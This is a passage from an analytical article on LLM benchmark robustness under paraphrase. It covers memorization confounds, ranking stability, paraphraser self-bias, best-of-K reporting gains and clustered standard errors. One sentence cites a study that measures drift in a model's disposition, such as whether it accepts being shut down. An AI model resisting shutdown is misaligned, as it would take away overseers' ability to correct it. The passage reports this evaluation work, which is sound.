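The title of *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* refers to another risk. A model that already knows the answer may put part of it into the query. The same could happen when a model or person who knows the answer paraphrases a benchmark question. If the original asks which gas plants take in from the air, the paraphrase might be "Which carbon-containing gas do plants absorb?" The answer is still carbon dioxide, but the question now contains a strong hint.

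The workers in UQV100 read about a situation and wrote queries in their own words, without seeing a query to reword. Someone who paraphrases a finished question tends to stay close to its structure and vocabulary. Benchmark designers could use the UQV100 method for everyday requests by describing a situation and asking people what they would write to a chatbot. This would produce more natural variety than paraphrasing, but also more requests that ask for slightly different things. It is less practical for exam questions, because the description would have to contain every fact in the question.

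### Memorized questions

If a model recalls answers from its training data when it sees a question's exact text, a lower score on rewrites means the original score was too high, not that the rewrites are confusing. Several studies mention this explanation but offer little evidence for it.

Lunardi and colleagues conjecture that older benchmarks have had more time to spread across the internet and into training data, so more models should do better on their original wording than on the rewrites. Across the study's six benchmarks, the correlation between release date and the number of such models was −0.33, which is in the expected direction but not significant. With only six benchmarks, the correlation would have to be beyond about −0.81 to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold. The test also had little chance of finding an effect because all six benchmarks appeared between 2017 and 2020, before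 the models in the study, so any of them could be in the training data.

Another of their observations is slight evidence against memorized wording being an important cause of instability. They reworded questions from both the test sets and the training sets of the benchmarks. Developers may legitimately use the training sets to train a model, so one might expect memorization to cause more instability on those questions. But the models' answers varied across rewordings in much the same way for both sets. However, they describe this result only in general terms, and they left out the training questions when they measured the loss of accuracy.

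*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested for memorization by rewording each question once. It used about 300 questions from each of two science exams, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and two models with 7 billion parameters each. Each model answered questions that the other had reworded.

| Model answering | Paraphraser | Exam | Original | Reworded |
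|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | ARC-Easy | 90% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | ARC-Challenge | 89% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Easy | 84% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 75% | 69% |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points in every comparison. Navarro Carranza suggests that memorization may be partly responsible, but he did not check whether the questions were in either model's training data. Flawed rewrites could also have lowered accuracy. His automatic checks required only that a rewrite was not empty, differed from the original and wasn't much shorter, and when he read some of the rewrites he found added and missing information. Since only one paraphraser rewrote the questions for each model, the 10-point drop on ARC-Easy could mean that Mistral is sensitive to rewording or that Qwen's paraphrases are poor.

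### What flips in both directions can show

Faghih and colleagues argue that memorization can't be the only explanation, because models also fail problems in the original wording and solve them when reworded. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1's flip rates correspond to about 13 problems that it failed in the original wording but usually solved when reworded, and about 17 where the reverse happened.

That is a sound argument against memorization as the sole cause, which is all they claim, but memorization could still contribute. Suppose rewording flips 60 of a model's 1,000 answers in each direction for reasons unrelated to training, and the model also loses 40 answers that it had memorized. Then 100 answers flip from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. The evidence of memorization is the difference of 40, and the many flips from wrong to right don't make it smaller.

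This difference is a good estimate only if the rewrites are as hard as the originals. If they are easier, the model will get some extra questions right and may show no drop even though it memorized many questions. If they are harder, a model that has never seen the benchmark will show a drop that looks like memorization.

In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem by training a model on test items, so that they knew exactly what it had seen. They used Llama-2 7B and 1,000 addition problems. GPT-4 wrote the templates, and the researchers kept seven. Before any training, the model did best with "Find the sum of" and worst with "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values". The researchers then trained it on 700 of the problems, each in one of the templates, and tested it on those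 problems in all the templates and on the 300 it hadn't seen.

For some lengths of sum, the model did better on unseen problems in an easy template than on problems from its training data in a hard one. A researcher who knew only the scores could have concluded that the unseen problems were the ones in the training data. The experiment was limited to one small model and one simple task, and it reworded the template instead of each item. But it shows that a drop on reworded questions, or the lack of one, doesn't by itself establish whether a model memorized the originals.

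In another of their experiments, the model saw each problem four times, either in four different templates or in one template repeated. Its average accuracy on three other templates was 61.4 per cent with the four templates and 71.0 per cent with the repeated one. What a model learns from one wording can therefore carry over to others, although some of the improvement may have come from general practice at addition. This means that rewording a question does not reliably remove the advantage of having seen it. A reworded GSM8K problem still has its original numbers, and the casual bug reports in the study by Kim and colleagues kept their error messages and file paths. Any of these details could let a model recognize the problem and recall the solution.

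### Separating the causes

A researcher can tell these explanations apart by adding new questions, human solvers and more paraphrasers to the test. For each possible cause of a drop, the table gives the result we would expect if it were the only cause.

| Cause of the drop | New, unpublished questions | People answering both versions | Several paraphrasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites are harder | Drop remains | People also do worse on rewrites | Drop remains if all of them make items harder |
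| One paraphraser's style | Drop remains | Depends on the style | Drop differs between paraphrasers |
| Memorized original wording | Drop disappears | No drop | Drop remains |
| Sensitivity to wording | Drop remains | No drop | Drop remains |

New questions are the most direct check for memorization. The researcher has the same paraphraser reword old and new questions and compares the two drops:

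effect of memorization = (original − reworded, old questions) − (original − reworded, new questions).

If a model falls from 90 to 84 per cent on the old questions and from 80 to 77 on the new ones, the estimate is 6 − 3 = 3 points. The new questions should be similar to the old ones in subject and style, so that rewording affects both in the same way, but they don't have to be exactly as hard. The method used to build *SWE-bench* can keep supplying such items, because programmers regularly report new problems and a researcher can select those that are more recent than a model's training data. New exam questions take more work to produce, and Mehrbakhsh and colleagues cite a warning that a benchmark may leak into training data as soon as someone publishes it or uses it to test a commercial model.

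Testing people on both versions of a question can show whether the rewrite is harder for them. Different people should answer each version, because anyone who has solved the original will find the rewrite easier. The groups must be fairly large. If people get about 80 per cent of answers right, 1,000 answers to each version would give the difference a standard error of roughly 1.8 points, enough to detect a gap of 5 points but not one of 2. People and models may also find different things hard. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people are not very sensitive to phrasing, which is plausible for their addition problems. If they are right, the model's trouble with "Perform an addition operation" should be counted as a weakness of the model, not attributed to a harder template.

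Every paraphraser should reword every question, and every model should answer all the versions. If Navarro Carranza's two models had also answered their own rewrites, he could have begun to separate a model's weakness from a paraphraser's quality. At least one paraphraser should be a person, because several language models could share a style. The researcher also has to compare how often each paraphraser changes a question's meaning.

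None of the studies discussed here used all of these controls. The strongest evidence that a model is sensitive to wording would be a drop in its score that appears on both old and new questions and with every paraphraser, but not when people answer the same questions.

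## Can models be ranked on reworded items?

A drop in accuracy on reworded items may not matter to someone choosing between two models. If both lose 5 points, for whatever reason, their order stays the same. It changes only if the higher-scoring model loses more points than the other, by a margin larger than the original gap between them. In practice, rewording often reorders models with similar scores but seldom those with very different scores. Whether the new order is meaningful depends on how the researcher chose the rewrites, the items and the score.

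### Stable in one study, unstable in another

Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording hardly changed the ranking of 34 models. For each of six exams, they compared the models' ranking by accuracy on the original questions with their ranking by median accuracy over 1,000 random mixes of wordings. Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases.

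Much of this contrast comes from how the researchers measured change. Lunardi and colleagues used Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs.

They found a τ above 0.9 on every exam. But 34 models form 561 pairs, so τ can be 0.9 even if the models in 28 pairs have swapped places. Romanou and colleagues count a ranking as changed if a single pair swaps. By that standard, most of the rankings in the other study would probably count as changed too.

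The 63 per cent figure also covers all fifteen of Brittlebench's alterations, including typing errors and padding. The table shows the six models' accuracy in per cent, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Original | Quotation marks before and after | Spaces before and after | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 81.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 78.5 | 62.0 | 78.5 | 78.1 |
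| Qwen-3 4B | 75.7 | 68.5 | 71.8 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 54.2 | 58.4 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 21.9 | 39.9 | 46.7 |

Padding questions with quotation marks lowers Qwen-3 8B's score more than twice as much as Qwen-3 4B's, so the smaller model overtakes it. Padding with spaces puts Qwen-3 8B ahead of Qwen-3 32B. Because every question gets the same padding, its effect on a model does not average out across questions the way the effects of independent rewrites do.

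All three kinds of paraphrase, including free rewording, kept the Qwen models in the same order but reversed the order of the two 70B Llama models, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3. When the prompt also included a few solved examples, Llama 3.3 stayed 6 to 7 points ahead under all three. A ranking on reworded questions can therefore still depend on the rest of the prompt.

The order of the models changed more on single benchmarks. The average rank correlation with the original order was 0.63 to 0.67 for quotation marks and line breaks, and 0.84 to 0.89 for paraphrases. With six models, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.89, so a paraphrase typically changed the order slightly more than that. Paraphrasing reordered the models only slightly more than adding spaces around punctuation, which gave a correlation of 0.91 and changed most of the models' average accuracy by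 less than 0.3 points.

Some disagreement remains, because two swaps among six models correspond to a τ of only 0.73. The models' range of ability explains a little of it. Lunardi and colleagues' models had average accuracies from 24 to 87 per cent, and about three quarters of the pairs were more than 10 points apart. Romanou and colleagues' six models ranged from 43 to 82 per cent, and two thirds of the pairs were that far apart. Chance probably matters more, because Romanou and colleagues ran each altered question once and some of their benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 questions. A median over 1,000 mixes removes nearly all the chance variation from the choice of rewrites. The mixes also include some questions in their original wording, which makes the two rankings more similar.

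A high τ doesn't establish the order of the top models, which is usually what buyers and developers care about. The four best models in Lunardi and colleagues' study scored 0.80, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.80 on the original MMLU questions. These scores are so close that they hardly established an order that rewording could change.

### Worst-case scores compare different wordings

Ranking models by their worst-case scores compares them on different texts. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, gave eight open models the same 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 altered versions of each problem. The versions included paraphrases and other changes, such as retelling a problem for a chef or a detective. These are some of the results on GSM8K, in per cent.

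| Model | Original right | Every version right | At least one version right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 99.0 |
| Phi-4 | 93.4 | 38.2 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6 | 27.6 | 98.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2 | 15.2 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6 | 18.8 | 97.4 |

Granite is 3.6 points ahead of Llama on the original problems but 3.6 points behind on the worst-case score. The two models may have failed different wordings of the same problem, since Cao and colleagues found that models seldom share a worst wording. So the worst-case score can suggest which model is more dependable, but not which does better on the same text.

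Counting an item as correct only if the model gets every version right makes it easier to tell very strong models apart. If one model fails 1 per cent of versions at random and another fails 2 per cent, their average accuracies differ by one percentage point, but their chances of getting all 21 versions of an item right are 81 and 65 per cent. This score also magnifies the effects of faulty rewrites and run-to-run noise, so a small difference in either could decide the ranking.

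Thakur and colleagues also conclude that the best models depend most on which wording they get. They find a correlation of 0.98 between a model's original accuracy and its net loss, which is the share of problems it can lose through rewording minus the share it can gain. Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that solves 95 per cent of the originals can gain at most 5 points and lose up to 95. Ranking models by this measure of fragility is therefore close to ranking them by accuracy. This weakens one of the study's checks, in which the fragility ranking barely changed (a correlation of at least 0.98) when other models wrote, validated and graded the reworded versions.

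Rankings may reflect more than the models' ability. In the study, Qwen3-8B solved only 48.0 per cent of the original GSM8K problems, while Faghih and colleagues measured 62.7 per cent for the far smaller Qwen-3 0.6B. Something other than mathematical ability, such as responses cut off before the answer, probably put the larger model near the bottom.

### Items chosen for one model's mistakes

To study unstable answers, Choi (2025) built *RoParQ* from only the items that produced them in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each reworded every question once. Llama then answered the original and both rewordings with the options in eight different orders. Choi kept an item only if Llama was right in all eight orders on exactly one or two of the three wordings. About a third of 31,610 items qualified.

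This rule necessarily makes Llama-3.1-8B look inconsistent. Suppose two models each change their answers on a random 20 per cent of items. If a researcher keeps only the items on which the first model changes its answer, that model will be unstable on all of them and the second on about 20 per cent.

Choi's results fit this pattern. The measure, XParaCon, is based on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of an item:

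XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation).

Converted back to points, Llama-3.1-8B's average standard deviation is 22 on general knowledge and 26 on mathematics, the highest of the ten models on both. Mistral-7B, which is much less accurate, averages 16 and 15. Llama may be less consistent than Mistral, but these items can't establish that.

The selection also complicates Choi's main experiment, which trained models to check their answers against a paraphrase. The training lowered Llama's standard deviation on general knowledge from 22 to 16 points. But the test consists of items on which the untrained Llama had been inconsistent, and almost any change to the model would make it inconsistent on a somewhat different set. Some improvement was therefore likely even if the training taught Llama nothing about paraphrase. The selection rule is a sensible way to find training material, but to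 rank models, researchers should choose items without looking at the answers of any model they want to compare.

### Rewrites from one company's model

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the two paraphrasers, was the most consistent model on both parts of RoParQ. It may have been the best of the ten, or it may have had an advantage on questions it had reworded itself. Choi also gave the paraphrasers the correct answers, so the rewrites could contain hints.

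Good evidence shows that models favour themselves when they write tests from scratch. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write the source texts for a translation test and grade the translations. The bias was strong enough for each model to rank itself first. Both the texts and the grading contributed to it, and asking for more diverse texts did not remove the models' stylistic habits. *Silencer* (2025) also reports self-bias in models that generate benchmarks. But the effect is probably smaller for rewrites, because a paraphraser starts from a fixed question and answer, which leaves less room for style.

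Judges can add their own bias when the items are open requests. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates that GPT and Claude judges give higher scores to models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges do not.

Direct evidence about rewrites is mixed. GPT-5's large loss on GPT-4o's paraphrases, discussed earlier, counts against favouritism. Lunardi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their paraphraser and also ranked it. It came fifth on the original questions, with an average accuracy of 0.83. The models just above and below it scored 0.84 and 0.81, so a gain of only a point or two from a familiar style could change its rank.

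A paraphraser can also change a ranking without favouring models from its own family. In Bentham and Srikumar's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 points ahead of GPT-OSS 20B on the original questions but 1 point behind it on Qwen3 4B's rewrites, many of which were faulty.

### Reporting the best wording

Developers who test their own models can try many wordings and publish the best result. Messing estimates how much this kind of selection is worth on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote on which of two responses is better. The estimate builds on a documented case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 and published only the top scorer. If the noise in a score has a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain from reporting the best of K attempts is

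gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ,

where the Zs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 attempts, the first factor is about 2.

Messing calculated the gain in Elo points, the leaderboard's unit, for three ways of scoring 4,676 matches. A model with a 56-point lead should win about 58 per cent of its matches.

| Scoring | Gain from the best of 27 | Projected gain with 3,464 votes per model |
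|---|---|---|
| One judge model with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| Average of three judges and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

More votes make human scores much harder to game, but they help little when the scores come from one judge and one prompt. Averaging over judges and prompts reduced the gain by 43 per cent on the existing matches.

These figures concern the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions, but the formula also applies to reworded benchmark items. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the standard error from wording was 2.1 points for one template and 0.7 for one set of independent rewrites. Reporting the best of 27 templates would add about 4 points to a model's score, while reporting the best of 27 complete sets of rewrites would add about 1.4.

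A developer who could choose the best wording for each question would gain far more. Thakur and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B solved 26.0 per cent of the problems in MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems, in their original wording and 69.6 per cent in at least one version. GPT-OSS-20B, the best of the eight models, solved 61.8 per cent of the originals. Llama-3.1-8B could therefore appear better than GPT-OSS-20B if its developer hand-picked the wordings.

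### Designing a fair comparison

The organizers of a comparison should finalize the rewrites before testing any model and give every model the same set. The two models Navarro Carranza tested answered different rewrites, so they can't be ranked on the results. Navarro Carranza recommends a fixed set of high-quality paraphrases for future tests. If a rewrite later proves faulty, the organizers should remove it for every model. Keeping the set private until the test is over makes it harder for developers to tune their models to it.

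The next step is to compare the models item by item. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question removes much of that shared difficulty. Wang's rule of thumb is that when two models of similar ability answer each of N questions once, with accuracy p, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N). At 80 per cent accuracy and 1,000 questions, this is 1.3 points, so a gap of less than about 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

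Rewrites of one question are not independent evidence, because a model that doesn't know the answer will tend to fail them all. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. His example closest to rewording is MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and clustering by problem raised it to 1.62. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

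For two models A and B, let d be the difference between their scores on one wording and d̄ the average difference over all n answers per model. Miller's formula for a paired and clustered standard error is then

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over items of (Σ over the item's wordings of (d − d̄))² ).

Deviations in the same direction within an item add up before squaring, which makes the error larger. If every item has the same number of rewrites, a researcher can get almost the same result by averaging the differences within each item and treating each average as one observation.

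Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applies the same principle to questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it accepts being shut down. Each of the 30 questions has six paraphrases, but Kaplan counts 30 independent units, not 180. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, performs clustered and paired comparisons of this kind.

### A worked example

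Suppose models A and B answer the same four rewrites of each of eight questions. R stands for a right answer and W for a wrong one, and the rewrites are in the same order for both models.

| Item | Model A | Model B | Average difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R R R R | R R R R | 0 |
| 2 | R R R R | R R R W | 0.25 |
| 3 | R R R W | R W W W | 0.50 |
| 4 | R R W W | R R W W | 0 |
| 5 | R R R R | R R W W | 0.50 |
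| 6 | R W W W | W W W W | 0.25 |
| 7 | W W W W | W W W W | 0 |
| 8 | R R W W | R R R W | −0.25 |

Model A answers 20 of 32 items correctly (62.5 per cent) and model B answers 15 (46.9 per cent), a difference of 15.6 points. The standard error of this difference depends on how it is calculated. A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error.

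| Calculation | Standard error (points) | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, 32 independent answers each | 12.3 | 1.27 |
| Separate scores, clustered by item | 18.6 | 0.84 |
| Paired, 32 independent differences | 7.9 | 1.97 |
| Paired, clustered by item | 9.4 | 1.67 |

The third calculation makes model A's lead barely significant, but only because it counts four rewrites of a question as four separate questions. The fourth calculation is the right one, and it shows that the lead could be due to chance. Pairing still halves the clustered standard error.

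Even the fourth calculation is optimistic with so few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that standard errors of this kind are unreliable on small benchmarks and recommend against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points. With rewrites, it is safest to apply that threshold to the number of original questions, so fifty questions with twenty rewrites each would count as fifty data points, even though they provide 1,000 answers.

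Clustering standard errors by item doesn't account for a paraphraser's habits, so the organizers also need several paraphrasers and should calculate the difference between the models separately for each. If model A leads by 4 points on one paraphraser's rewrites and trails by 3 on another's, neither result justifies ranking one model above the other, even if both standard errors are small.

### Why one robustness ranking is not enough

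Some researchers rank models by how little their answers change when the prompt changes, instead of by accuracy. Such a ranking may hold for only one kind of prompt change. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three sets of objective questions, including MMLU, and three sets of questions about beliefs and values, such as the Political Compass Test. They reworded the instruction, not the question, and defined consistency as the share of prompt versions that produce the model's most common answer to an item.

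| Change to the prompt | Consistency, objective questions | Consistency, belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Over all six sets, consistency averaged 0.913 with paraphrased instructions and 0.407 with reordered options. A model can therefore be consistent when instructions are paraphrased but much less so when options are reordered. The models also differed significantly in which changes affected them most, and Qwen handled reordered options better than the others.

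The option-order figures may be too low. Consistency on an objective question can't be lower than the share of versions the model answers correctly, so 0.485 would mean the models got fewer than half of these questions right after reordering. Many models from these families score well above that on MMLU. The analysis may have compared the letters the models chose instead of the options those letters stood for. A model that always picked the same option would then seem to change its answer whenever the option moved. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the originals, but do not clearly describe the same step for reordered options.

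Brittlebench supports the broader point without relying on those figures. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model loses under the most damaging kind of padding and the most damaging kind of paraphrase.

| Model | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 5.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 5.41 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.61 | 0.00 |

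Of the eight models, GPT-5 lost the least from padding with stray characters and the most from paraphrase, while Llama 3.1 8B lost the most from padding and nothing from paraphrase. Averaging the two losses would make GPT-5 and Qwen-3 32B look about equally robust, at 3.2 and 3.0 points, although GPT-5 is sensitive to paraphrase and Qwen-3 32B to padding.
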